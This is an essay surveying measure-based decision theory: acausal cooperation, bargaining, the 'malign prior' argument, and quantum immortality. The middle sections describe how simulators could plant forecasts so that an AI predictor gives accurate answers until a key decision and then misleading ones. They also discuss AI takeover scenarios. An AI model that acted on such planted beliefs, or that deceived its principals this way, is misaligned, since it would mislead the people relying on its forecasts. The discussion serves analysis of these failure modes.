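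A more serious difficulty is that Ada may be more similar to some agents than to others. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, proposes a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, also doubts that ECL should change anyone's priorities.

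This objection holds even in a large universe, because size multiplies the losses from giving as much as the gains. Suppose that if Ada gives, other music-lovers become *s* more likely to give and garden-lovers become *d* more likely. With equal weights on the two universes, her gain is 4*d* − 2*s*, so she should give only if *d* is more than half of *s*. If both are 1%, she still gains, as Oesterheld argued. But if *s* is 100% and *d* is 10%, she loses 1.6. The all-computations view makes a high *s* hard to avoid, because Ada's exact copies share her values and always do what she does.

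Oesterheld's best reply is that a decision theory tells agents how to pursue goals, not which goals to have, so two agents could use the same reasoning and want entirely different things. That makes a high *d* possible, but it doesn't show that *d* is more than half of *s*. Another reply applies to agents who can predict each other well. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are linked that come true if the agents hold them. If Ada and Ben both believe that they will choose alike, and act on that belief, they will choose alike, but Ada can't bring this about by herself.

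### Guessing what strangers want

Even if Ben would cooperate, Ada might not know that he likes gardens. Suppose that only a fraction *q* of what each agent makes is what the other wanted. The swap then brings Ada 8*q*(1 − m), so with equal weights the agents gain from it only if *q* is more than half.

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission can ruin the result. For example, an agent that understood everything we value except our dislike of boredom might repeat a single wonderful experience forever. If other agents' values are equally fragile, *q* could be close to zero.

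Oesterheld replies that in ECL we don't have to please any particular species. If the values that exist are close together, something meant for one species that doesn't suit it will probably suit another, but if they form small, widely separated clusters, getting a species' values even slightly wrong benefits no one. He suggests studying human psychology and how evolution shapes values, or leaving the task to more capable successors. Stein-Perlman expects a mature civilization to learn which values exist by simulating other universes.

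Critics sometimes conclude that we should stick to our own values, since those are the only ones we know. Oesterheld answers that we don't know how common ours are either. People on Earth disagree about what matters, and nothing suggests that any one person's values are especially common elsewhere. This is a good reply if we have some idea how much weight different kinds of universe have. Without a measure, Ada can't estimate how common any value is, however many civilizations she simulates.

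### Settling the terms

Suppose Ada and Ben know everything about each other and share a measure that gives A four times the weight of B. They still have to choose among many deals that would benefit both. One option is to make their gains equal, as Oesterheld suggests in his discussion of fair weights. Ada then gives 1 unit of music, Ben gives 4 units of gardens, and each gains 0.8. Another option is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. Ada then gives 1.25 units of music and gains 0.6, while Ben gains 1.2.

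The equal-gains rule sounds fair, but nothing establishes that a unit of Ada's utility is worth the same as a unit of Ben's, and doubling all of Ben's numbers would change its answer. The Nash solution doesn't change when we rescale anyone's utility. Treutlein thinks agents who cannot communicate might settle on it because it follows from a few plausible principles.

Game theory doesn't settle what the agents should trade. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about how everyone's actions are related in which each agent does as well as it can, given what its own action indicates about the others. Treutlein proves that every deal that leaves everyone better off than acting alone is such an equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore be rational, but in endlessly many different forms.

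The timing of the deal matters too. Suppose Ada and Ben know that one of their universes has four times the weight of the other, but haven't worked out which. With the full swap, one of them will lose 1.6 and the other will gain 5.6, for an average gain of 2. This is better than either of the deals above, so both should commit to it now, although one of them will regret it later. Oesterheld recommends committing early in a similar case, in which two people with different tastes will share control of a cake machine but don't yet know which flavour it makes. But the flavour could have been different, whereas the length of a program is a mathematical fact. This makes Ada's position more like the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi, and people who would pay Omega after a coin toss may refuse to go through with the swap.

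Treutlein shows that with more than two agents, the Nash solution is sometimes unstable, because a group can do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. Some stable deal always exists if each agent's utility is a sum over universes and anyone who leaves expects the worst response the others could make while still cooperating efficiently with one another. If those who leave instead expect the others to go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable deal. One reason is that cooperation can hurt bystanders. For example, someone who loves music and cares only about universe A would be worse off when Ada replaces music with gardens.

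Every bargaining rule also needs a starting point, which is what each side would do without a deal. The obvious choice is for everyone to pursue their own goals, but an agent might adopt a more damaging default to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that a deal reached from such threats can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He doesn't think coercion should matter in ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but he leaves open whether threats could influence what agents expect of one another.

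## Can simulators gain influence over agents who decide by measure?

Ada and Ben could trade because each could predict the other. But someone who knows how you make predictions may be able to distort them. According to the "malign prior" argument, this could happen to anyone who predicts with the universal distribution (also called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior). Some of the short programs that get the most weight might contain civilizations that want to influence what you expect.

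### Forecasts from another universe

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the argument in a 2016 blog post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) works it out in more detail. Suppose you use the universal distribution to predict what a person will type next. One program for this simulates our universe and reads off what happens at the person's keyboard. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours and written down what the person types. The universal distribution ignores how long a program takes to run, so the second program gets more weight if it is shorter.

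The inhabitants of that other universe could exploit this in four steps:

1. They discover that their physics is simple, so programs that read bits from their universe have a lot of weight.
2. They search other universes for people who are about to make important decisions using the universal distribution.
3. They work out what those people have observed so far, and write it where a short program would look for output. In the Game of Life, this might be a single cell that the program reads at regular intervals.
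4. They keep writing accurate forecasts until the important decision, then write whatever forecast will lead to the choice they want.

Xu argues that a program can forecast accurately and then deceive without an extra instruction telling it when to switch. The program specifies only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants come up with the plan themselves.

### Counting the bits

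The simulators' influence still depends on how much measure their program has relative to the honest one. Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading a cell might together take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The honest program doesn't need these bits.

But the honest program has to specify one keyboard out of everything in the universe, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The simulators can ignore nearly all of these places because they care only about important decisions, preferably ones made with a universal machine that gives their own universe a short description. People who discuss the argument call this advantage the "anthropic update".

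Suppose the laws of our universe take 300 bits to describe and the keyboard takes another 200. The simulators divide their forecasts among many targets. If a target gets 1/1,024 of the forecasts, its weight falls as much as if the program were ten bits longer.

| Cost in bits | Honest program | Simulators with fewer targets | Simulators with more targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulators' universe and the reading rule | 0 | 128 | 128 |
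| The laws of our universe | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The keyboard | 200 | 52 | 82 |
| Total | 500 | 480 | 510 |

In the middle column, the simulators have about a million times the weight of the honest program, so they control almost the entire prediction. In the last column, the honest program has about a thousand times their weight. The argument therefore works only if the simulators save more than 128 bits by ignoring places that don't matter to them.

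Nobody knows whether simulators would gain this influence. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses account for a saving of only 30 to 40 bits, so most of the saving would have to come from ignoring the dust and the stars. One reviewer of Xu's post complained that verbal arguments make it hard to compare "the number of pigeons versus the number of holes", and asked for attempts at numerical estimates.

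Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to a similar view. He had assumed that a preference for simplicity would rule the simulators out, but changed his mind because the universal distribution doesn't assume that the predictor is a machine inside the universe it predicts. It therefore assigns a low probability to the predictor's observations coming from a robot's camera, and the simulators can explain why they do. He still guesses that the problem doesn't arise in practice. For it to arise, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and contain a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care very much about influencing other universes.

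Vanessa Kosoy drew a different lesson in the comments on Xu's post. She argued that the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations, regardless of the details of the universal distribution. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the universe instead, so they don't need the added complexity of specifying where the keyboard is, and the simulators lose their main advantage. Malign hypotheses would still exist, but they would no longer have a much higher prior probability than the true one.

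### Could anyone carry it out?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a practical objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The simulators could influence the universal distribution, but no computer can calculate it, so they couldn't run simulations to find anyone who uses it or to predict the effects of their influence. They could find people who use a practical approximation and predict its effects, but they couldn't influence it, because a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate an entire universe first is extremely slow.

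A reader answered that you can manipulate a decision without reproducing the whole process behind it. An expert on a government panel can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without creating a copy of the government. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) adds that favouring fast programs may not help, because a short, fast program could reason about simulators in general terms without running their universe.

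Another reviewer of Xu's post pointed out that with enough data, the universal distribution predicts as well as any program can in a computable world, so programs that keep misleading you lose their weight. But the simulators may need to deceive you only once. If the decision is irreversible, or you never find out whether the forecast was right, losing weight afterwards does them little harm.

### A version without short programs

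In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the argument doesn't depend on the universal distribution. In his story, aliens demand territory, and humanity asks an honest AI forecaster how likely humanity's president is to approve of the decision ten years later if humanity fights, and how likely if it concedes. By ordinary reasoning, fighting is more likely to win approval.

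But the forecaster considers that it might be in a simulation. A short simulation containing only the forecaster and its inputs takes little compute, so a rich civilization could run millions of them. The forecaster concludes that it is probably in one, and that most civilizations able to run them have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Such simulators would show it an approving president if it recommended conceding and a disapproving one if it recommended fighting. It therefore predicts that conceding will win approval, and the real humans give up their planets.

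Suppose that in the original situation, the president approves with probability 90% after fighting and 20% after conceding. In the simulations, the president always approves after conceding and never after fighting. The original and each simulation have equal weight.

| Simulated copies per original | Probability of being simulated | Predicted approval after fighting | Predicted approval after conceding |
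|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 9% | 92% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 99.92% |

A single copy is enough to reverse the advice, and Matolcsi expects far more in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Biological minds living through their species' most important millennium use only a minute fraction of a universe's energy. He thinks simulated minds would vastly outweigh the real ones even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilization devotes a billionth of its resources to simulating them.

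The people who asked for the forecast may not share the forecaster's odds. In the story, a farmer who has lost his home objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence a forecaster, and the forecaster agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed.

### Weighing the stakes

Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was asking for a probability. In the original situation, the decision affects many planets for a very long time, but in a short simulation it affects almost nothing. An agent that adds up what its choice changes everywhere will give the simulations little weight, even if it is almost certainly in one.

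To compare the two methods with the same numbers of copies, suppose fighting is worth 1,000,000 units more than conceding in the original situation. The simulators have enough resources to make a total of 999 units, divided equally among the copies, depend on the agent conceding.

| Simulated copies per original | Probability of being simulated | Value of conceding in each copy | Value of conceding in all copies | Value of fighting in the original |
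|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 999 | 999 | 1,000,000 |
| 9 | 90% | 111 | 999 | 1,000,000 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1 | 999 | 1,000,000 |

The agent fights in every case. If the simulators run more copies, the agent is more likely to be in a simulation but has less to gain in each one. The simulators can increase the total gain only by using more resources. An updateless agent already chooses this way.

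Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing about simulations in 2024, he thought he was probably in a brief simulation of someone writing about simulations, and that he might well see a message of thanks in the sky before it ended. He would still refuse a $100 bet on seeing the message, because money is worthless in a simulation that is about to stop. This explains how he should bet but not what he should expect to see. One reader who liked the argument said he was still confused about why he doesn't expect to see anything like that message.

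Another reader suggested building the forecaster to care only about giving its makers accurate answers in the original universe, not in simulations. But this requires the forecaster to know what counts as the original, and *Some problems with making induction benign* describes a way around such a rule. The simulators could build "zoos", real planets that resemble Earth, and influence what happens there. A forecaster could give the zoos less weight because they control less of the universe. But if it wrongly believed that some worthless region of space was important, the simulators could increase the zoos' weight by giving them control of that region.

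The stakes therefore have to be right before the agent makes its predictions. A reader of that post replied that an agent with the correct values would weigh the stakes correctly without any special rule, but admitted that this moves the problem elsewhere, because an agent might have to learn its values by observing a human teacher. Simulators who can distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort the values it learns.

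### When the simulators pay

The simulations had little influence on the agent's decision because the agent had little to gain in them. Suppose the simulators instead promise that, if the agent concedes, they will create in their own universe 2,000,000 units of what it values. If the agent gives the two universes equal weight and expects the simulators to keep their promise, conceding gains 2,000,000 units and loses 1,000,000, so an agent that weighs the stakes will concede.

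In a comment on his 2024 post, Matolcsi calls this "a fair deal". The agent ends up with more of what it wants, and the simulators aren't exploiting a mistake about probabilities. This is acausal trade, in which the simulators make their offer by running simulations. They also have to give up much more. Showing the forecaster an approving president takes almost no resources, but an agent that weighs the stakes won't concede for less than 1,000,000 units.

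People could make such an offer too. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi argues that simulations could persuade an AI to let humanity live after it has seized power, because it might be in a simulation run by a civilization that rewards mercy. He traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and notes that it appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that decision theory won't save us in this way.

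Penalties are harder to justify as deals. If the simulators threaten to destroy 2,000,000 units unless the agent gives up 1,000,000, conceding again looks better by 1,000,000, but it leaves the agent worse off than if the simulators had never existed. The agent might do better with a policy of ignoring threats, since simulators who foresee this have no reason to threaten it. If it concedes, it loses 1,000,000 units for certain. If it refuses, it loses 2,000,000 only if the simulators carry out the threat, so refusing is better when the chance of that is less than half.

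Readers of Wyeth's post disagreed about whether such a policy solves the malign prior problem. One thought that an agent with a good decision theory would refuse to cooperate with simulators who intervene only because they expect it to give in. Another replied that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory. To the agent, beliefs that simulators have planted look like any other beliefs about the world.

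It is also unclear what the simulators would want. One reader of Matolcsi's post argued that without evidence of their preferences, an action is as likely to displease them as to please them, so the agent should ignore them. Matolcsi answered that all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what the various simulators value and serves those values. This makes it hard to claim complete ignorance of what simulators want, although an agent may still be unable to tell which ones it would be serving.

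### Which simulators matter?

Suppose one civilization wants humanity to concede and another wants it to fight. On machine V, the program for the first civilization's universe is 20 bits shorter than the program for the second's, so the first gets about a million times the weight. On machine W, the second civilization has the advantage. If simulators dominate the forecasts, a forecaster will recommend conceding if it uses V and fighting if it uses W.

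According to Xu, simulators seeking influence should look for people whose universal machine gives a short description of the simulators' universe, and ignore everyone else. Your choice of machine therefore affects who will try to influence you.

Xu argues that simulators with opposing aims may not cancel one another out, because weight falls so quickly with program length that a single simple universe may dominate. Even if a hundred civilizations had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1% and leave the other decisions to the rest. He suggests choosing the machine according to precise details of history, which would take a lot of computation to simulate. Simulators would then find it hard to tell which agents' machines favoured them, though some might have enough computing power to find out.

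Even when the agent weighs the stakes, its decision still depends on the choice of machine. The promised 2,000,000 units were enough because the agent gave the simulators' universe as much weight as its own. If another machine needs 20 more bits to specify the simulators' universe and no more for ours, the promise is worth only about 2 units, and the agent should refuse.

One of Wyeth's readers concluded that a malign prior is one that leads to bad acausal trades. If your measure gives another universe too much weight, its inhabitants can get your whole universe in exchange for a small share of theirs. Wyeth replied that an agent following causal decision theory would make such concessions only to the inhabitants of the universe it believed it was in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief. The reader answered that experience can't do this if the simulations look exactly like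 the original until it is too late. He eventually agreed that real AI systems probably wouldn't be vulnerable, because they won't reason from a fixed prior and will have time to consider such problems.

Dai had made a related point about evidence, in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Another uneventful day need not make simulators less likely, because they can stop a simulation soon after intervening in it, then use the computer to start a new one from the latest point in the original history. There would always be many simulations in which nothing strange had happened yet.

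### If the weights are preferences

A caring measure seems to remove the problem. Its weights can't be too high or too low, so an agent that gives up its planets for 2,000,000 units elsewhere gets what it wants. Simulators in simple universes would also have little to offer someone like Matolcsi, whose care for a world, as described in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, depends little on its simplicity.

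This is a good answer for an agent whose preferences are already settled. But someone might adopt the universal distribution as a caring measure because it is mathematically elegant, without noticing which civilizations it favours. They would then make the same trades as someone with mistaken beliefs, and might regret them too.

The problem is worse for an agent that is still working out what it values. Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal distribution to construct a utility function and let it control the entire future. Xu expects simulators to compete for influence over such an important decision, so the resulting preferences would probably come from some simulated universe. Human values might get a share if the simulators traded with one another. The agent would then correctly weigh every outcome by preferences that the simulators had chosen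 for it.

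## Does deciding by measure support quantum or big-world immortality?

Deciding by measure doesn't support quantum or big-world immortality, the idea that you should expect to live forever. Some people argue for it on the grounds that if every outcome happens somewhere, someone with your memories survives every danger, and you will never find yourself in a branch where you are dead. That conclusion doesn't follow for an agent that weighs outcomes by measure, and nothing in the debate gives anyone a reason to risk their life. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) suggests even odds for some version of the idea, but opens with a warning that it is never an argument for suicide and urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.

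### Two versions of the argument

The quantum version assumes the many-worlds interpretation. Suppose a person's survival depends on the result of a quantum measurement. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, argued that the usual rule for turning branches into probabilities fails here, because probabilities "have no meaning" for an observer who is dead. Only one observer has experiences both before and after the measurement, so she should be certain of finding herself alive. But in almost all branches, other people would see her die.

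David Lewis reasoned similarly in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a 2001 lecture published in 2004. The post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes his claim that nobody should expect the experience of being dead, "because there is no such experience", but suggests that we can still expect to have no further experiences. For example, someone about to split into two people, one of whom will never wake up, could divide her expectations evenly between them and expect no further experiences as the one who never wakes.

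Quantum immortality extends Tegmark's argument to every cause of death, since even the worst danger leaves a survivor in some small branch. Tegmark did not go that far. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, reports three conditions Tegmark placed on the argument: the chance must be truly quantum, the person must have no time to become aware of the result, and nobody may be left injured but alive. Most causes of death do not meet these conditions. Tegmark expected his own awareness to fade gradually in old age, with no sharp line between living and dying.

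The big-world version doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, so a large and varied enough universe contains exact copies of you, some of whom live through the moment that kills you here. Whether such a copy's survival counts as yours depends on what makes a later person the same person as you. Turchin compares the main views on this.

| What makes a later person you | Many quantum branches | A very large universe | Only the universe we can see |
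|---|---|---|---|
| The same information in the mind | You survive | You survive | You die |
| An unbroken causal connection | You survive | You die | You die |

There are even more survivors on the all-computations view, because for any moment of your life, some program produces that moment and follows it with a rescue. But if that program is 60 bits longer than one in which events take their normal course, it has only about a billionth of a billionth of the weight.

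Supporters point out that we aren't surprised to live on a habitable planet, even though most planets are lifeless. *the map of quantum big world immortality* describes quantum immortality as the same idea applied to the future instead of the past. A commenter replied that a branch with very low measure deserves the same attitude as a very improbable event. The two cases also differ because we already know that we are on a habitable planet, but nobody facing a danger knows yet that they will survive it.

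### Dividing by the survivors

In an abstract gamble, an agent that declines has an ordinary future worth 100 in all its branches. An agent that accepts has a future worth 1,000 in 1/1,000 of the measure and doesn't exist in the rest.

| | Measure in which the agent is alive | Value of its future there | Measure-weighted sum | Average over survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
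| Accept | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The weighted sum multiplies the value of each future by its measure, so accepting is worth 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. Averaging over the survivors then divides this by their measure, which gives 1,000 again. The whole case for accepting comes from this division, called renormalization because it rescales the survivors' weights to add up to one. In a single world, a gamble with one chance in a thousand of survival would also be worth 1, so other branches don't make the gamble any better.

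The philosopher Peter J. Lewis (not David) took this step explicitly, writing that the probabilities "need to be renormalized until they sum to one". Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, calls it "premature renormalization". A survivor can be certain of having survived, but that doesn't entitle anyone to the same certainty beforehand, when most of the measure still leads to death.

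Bayesian updating also rescales weights, but only after evidence has ruled something out. An agent considering the gamble has no evidence against the branches in which it dies. An updateless agent wouldn't discard them even after surviving, just as it doesn't discard the tails-world when Omega's coin lands heads. It therefore uses the weighted sum and declines the gamble, unless its utility function implies otherwise.

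Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, explains why the mistake is tempting. As in his exchange with Dai about the oracle, he distinguishes the measure of an experience from its effective probability, which is its share of the total measure. In ordinary life the total stays constant, so the two rise and fall together, but the total shrinks when people die. After the gamble, every surviving version of the agent has won, so the effective probability of having won is one, but the winners have no more measure than if the losers had survived.

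Mallah also considers a case where death takes a few minutes. There would then be two groups of people, one healthy and one dying, and it would be obvious that something terrible had happened. The healthy group gains nothing when the others die. Immediate deaths would have left the survivors in exactly the same condition, so the speed of death makes no difference to how bad the outcome is.

The same reasoning applies to the big-world version. Suppose a danger kills half of the identical people on many distant planets. Each person killed loses a life, and their consciousness doesn't pass to the survivors elsewhere. Mallah thinks that believers in quantum immortality must assume both that a consciousness follows one path at random and that this path is drawn only from those that continue. Nothing in the physics supports either assumption.

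Turchin suggests that a person could regain lost measure by forgetting. If two people differ only in their first memory and both forget it, they then have the same mind, so by one way of counting, each has doubled in measure. Forgetting a thousand bits would multiply someone's measure by about 10^301. Turchin admits that an agent trying to increase its measure in this way would behave absurdly. An agent that cares about outcomes also gains nothing, because forgetting doesn't bring anyone back and there are still only two people.

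### Is it only a question of values?

The reader who questioned whether quantum immortality belonged on Dai's 2012 list thought the only hard question was what to value, and that once this was settled, causal and evidential decision theory would give the same answer as UDT. They do give the same answer about the gamble, since neither theory has an agent ignore futures in which it is dead.

Before UDT, Dai had considered the idea that a decision only selects the branch in which your consciousness continues. That idea implies immortality, because no consciousness could continue into a branch where you are dead. On the updateless account, the decision instead affects how much measure each outcome has. Accepting the gamble reduces the measure in which you are alive from 1 to 1/1,000, which is a loss to anyone who values being alive.

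*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the believer by separating two questions. The first, "What should I expect to happen?", covers every branch, and you answer it with the usual quantum weights. The second, "In which future should I expect to find myself?", covers only the branches that contain you. The paper compares the second question to asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child. Futures without a child are irrelevant to that question, so you leave them out instead of giving them a value of zero.

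The comparison shows that the second question makes sense, but not that its answer should guide the choice. You could provide an excellent home and still have good reasons not to have a child. Similarly, knowing that every survivor of the gamble will be happy helps you plan for being a survivor, but to decide whether to accept, you also have to consider what happens if you don't survive.

The paper concludes that the real dispute is over which utility function is rational, and that physics cannot settle it. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) supports part of this conclusion. Adlam argues that when several identical people exist in one world, no physical process determines which of them "I" am, and that the probability someone uses to bet on being a particular one of them only encodes their practical goals. If so, "I should expect to survive" may only express a decision to care about the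 survivors. It doesn't report a hidden fact about where a consciousness will go.

The paper also tries to show that people could live more comfortably with the believer's attitude. It imagines a civilization discovering that its power stations should have destroyed it many times over the past twenty years. People are terrified at first, but most eventually stop worrying because the world around them seems safe and prosperous. This is psychologically plausible, but it gives an agent that decides by measure no reason to keep the power stations running, because almost all the people who would have objected are dead.

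The physicist Sean Carroll rejects quantum immortality for a different reason. He argues that a gain in one branch doesn't compensate a person who loses in another, since the two are separate people once the branches divide. An updateless agent can't use this argument, because it accepts losses in one place for larger gains elsewhere whenever it pays Omega. It declines the gamble because the gains are too small given the weight of the branches where they occur.

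### What if the agent wants something unusual?

In December 2001, in the discussion *relevance of the real measure*, George Levy argued that the merit of a plan that leaves you alive only where you prosper depends on whose future you count. If you consider only your own measure, and assume you go on living, the plan seems certain to succeed. If you consider your family, it usually fails, and it makes more sense to work overtime and buy life insurance.

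Suppose your family's future is worth 100 to them if you decline the gamble, 200 if you win it and 20 if you die. Accepting is then worth 200 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.999, or about 20, compared with 100 for declining. Renormalizing over the family's survivors doesn't change this, because they are alive in every branch, including those where you die.

Turchin describes people who care only that some world contains a certain thing. Suppose an agent wants only for a happy version of itself to exist somewhere. On the all-computations view, some program contains that happy version whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to accept the gamble. For the same reason, merely listing outcomes gave no reason to rescue the drowning child.

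A harder case is an agent that cares only about the average quality of its future moments. Dai's procedure permits this preference because it allows a utility function over whole combinations of histories. UDT recommends that such an agent accept the gamble, because the agent's own utility function divides by the total measure of its future moments.

Very few people have this preference. The agent would accept even if winning raised the value of its future only from 100 to 101, giving up 99.9% of its measure for an improvement of 1%. Applied to a whole life, the same rule counts more good years as a loss if they are slightly less good than the earlier ones. Mallah discussed the subject with many believers and concluded that they did want more life in total but had confused measure with probability.

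The rule also becomes unstable if every computation exists, because the agent has to decide which moments to average. Suppose it includes instances it can't affect, with a total measure of 9 and an average quality of 80. Declining gives an average of (9 × 80 + 1 × 100)/10 = 82. Accepting gives (9 × 80 + 0.001 × 1,000)/9.001, or about 80.1, so the agent now declines. Its choice depends on how well distant instances with its memories are doing, which seems irrelevant to whether its own life is worth keeping.

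### Surviving in decline

David Lewis argued that if people should always expect to survive, they should expect to live forever in an increasingly damaged state, because most ways of barely escaping death leave a person worse off. According to Papineau, Lewis considered this a reason to hope that the many-worlds interpretation is false, but not a reason to believe that it is.

István Aranyosi, whom Turchin discusses, replied that suffering requires consciousness, which severe brain damage removes, so a conscious survivor is more likely to have avoided the harm altogether. Turchin objects that some chronic illnesses cause great suffering without affecting consciousness. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) treats the worry as a problem about which later person counts as you, and answers it by combining Lewis's own account of persons with Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory.

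Weighting years by measure gives a simpler answer. Suppose half of a person's remaining measure disappears each year after their 110th birthday. By the age of 140, about a billionth is left. Weighted by measure, the years they complete after 110 add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds one year at full measure. Renormalizing would reset the measure to one every year and make the total infinite. An agent that doesn't renormalize gives little weight to the endless decline that Lewis feared, provided that the suffering doesn't grow as fast as the measure shrinks.

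Tegmark conceded that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet. Mallah generalized this, arguing that someone who was immortal should be astonished to find themselves at an ordinary age, because an endless old age would contain infinitely more moments than an ordinary lifetime. This objection assumes that you can treat your present moment as a random pick from all your moments, the kind of assumption Dai abandoned. Mallah's point about shrinking measure doesn't depend on that assumption.

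### Would survival be evidence?

Tegmark thought that a person who repeatedly survived against the odds would have strong evidence for many worlds, although she could never convince anyone else. Mallah disagreed, arguing that if 200 people each face an even chance of death, about 100 will survive whether there is one world or many, so surviving isn't evidence for either theory. Turchin replies that if the 200 faced twenty such dangers, the chance that a single world would contain any survivors would be only about one in several thousand, so a survivor would have evidence for a much larger reality.

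Papineau has denied this too, arguing that a survivor learns "I survived", whereas many worlds guarantee only that someone survived. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* points out that Roger White similarly objected to explaining the constants of physics by a multiverse, because many universes make it likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. Anyone who accepts Papineau's argument may therefore have to give up that explanation, which is one of the attractions of the all-computations view.

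The answer doesn't affect whether the gamble is worth taking. Good evidence that the other branches exist is also evidence that the deaths in them are real. As Mallah notes, even a survivor with excellent evidence for many worlds would lose half of their remaining measure by facing another even chance of death.

### Seven coins and a digit of pi

James Miller devised a puzzle about two kinds of luck, and he and Turchin present it as a model of surviving the dangers of advanced AI. A person guesses a digit of pi they don't know. They will survive the night if the guess is right (probability 1/10) or if seven quantum coins all land heads (probability 1/128). If they are certain to survive, how confident should they be in the guess?

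| Method | Guess is right | Guess is wrong, but the coins land heads |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without renormalizing | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Renormalize over all the ways of surviving | 93% | 7% |
| Assume survival whether the guess is right or wrong | 10% | 90% |

The second row seems to let someone predict a digit of pi by going to sleep. The third row avoids this by treating an unlikely run of heads as certain whenever the guess is wrong. Miller and Turchin consider three responses: give up on such probabilities, accept that people can predict pi this way, or suppose that present circumstances already favour your future survival. They take the third seriously because they find the first two so unsatisfactory.

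An updateless agent can use the first row and look at the terms of the bet. Suppose it can choose between $1 if the guess is right and $10 if the guess is wrong, and it can collect only if it survives. The first option is worth 10 cents on average and the second about 7 cents, so it chooses the first. If its family collects whether or not it survives, the first option is still worth 10 cents, but the second is worth $9, so it chooses the second. The agent switches from betting on its guess to betting against it without having learned anything about pi. In Dai's game with the ten-sided die, the best answer also depended on who received the reward.

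The two kinds of luck also differ in what the multiverse contains. The coins all land heads in 1/128 of the branches, whichever digit is correct. A wrong guess, however, is wrong in every branch that follows from it. Its 10% chance of being right described only the person's ignorance of mathematics. A very large universe might contain someone just like them who was asked about a different digit and guessed correctly, but that wouldn't increase the measure of survivors here.
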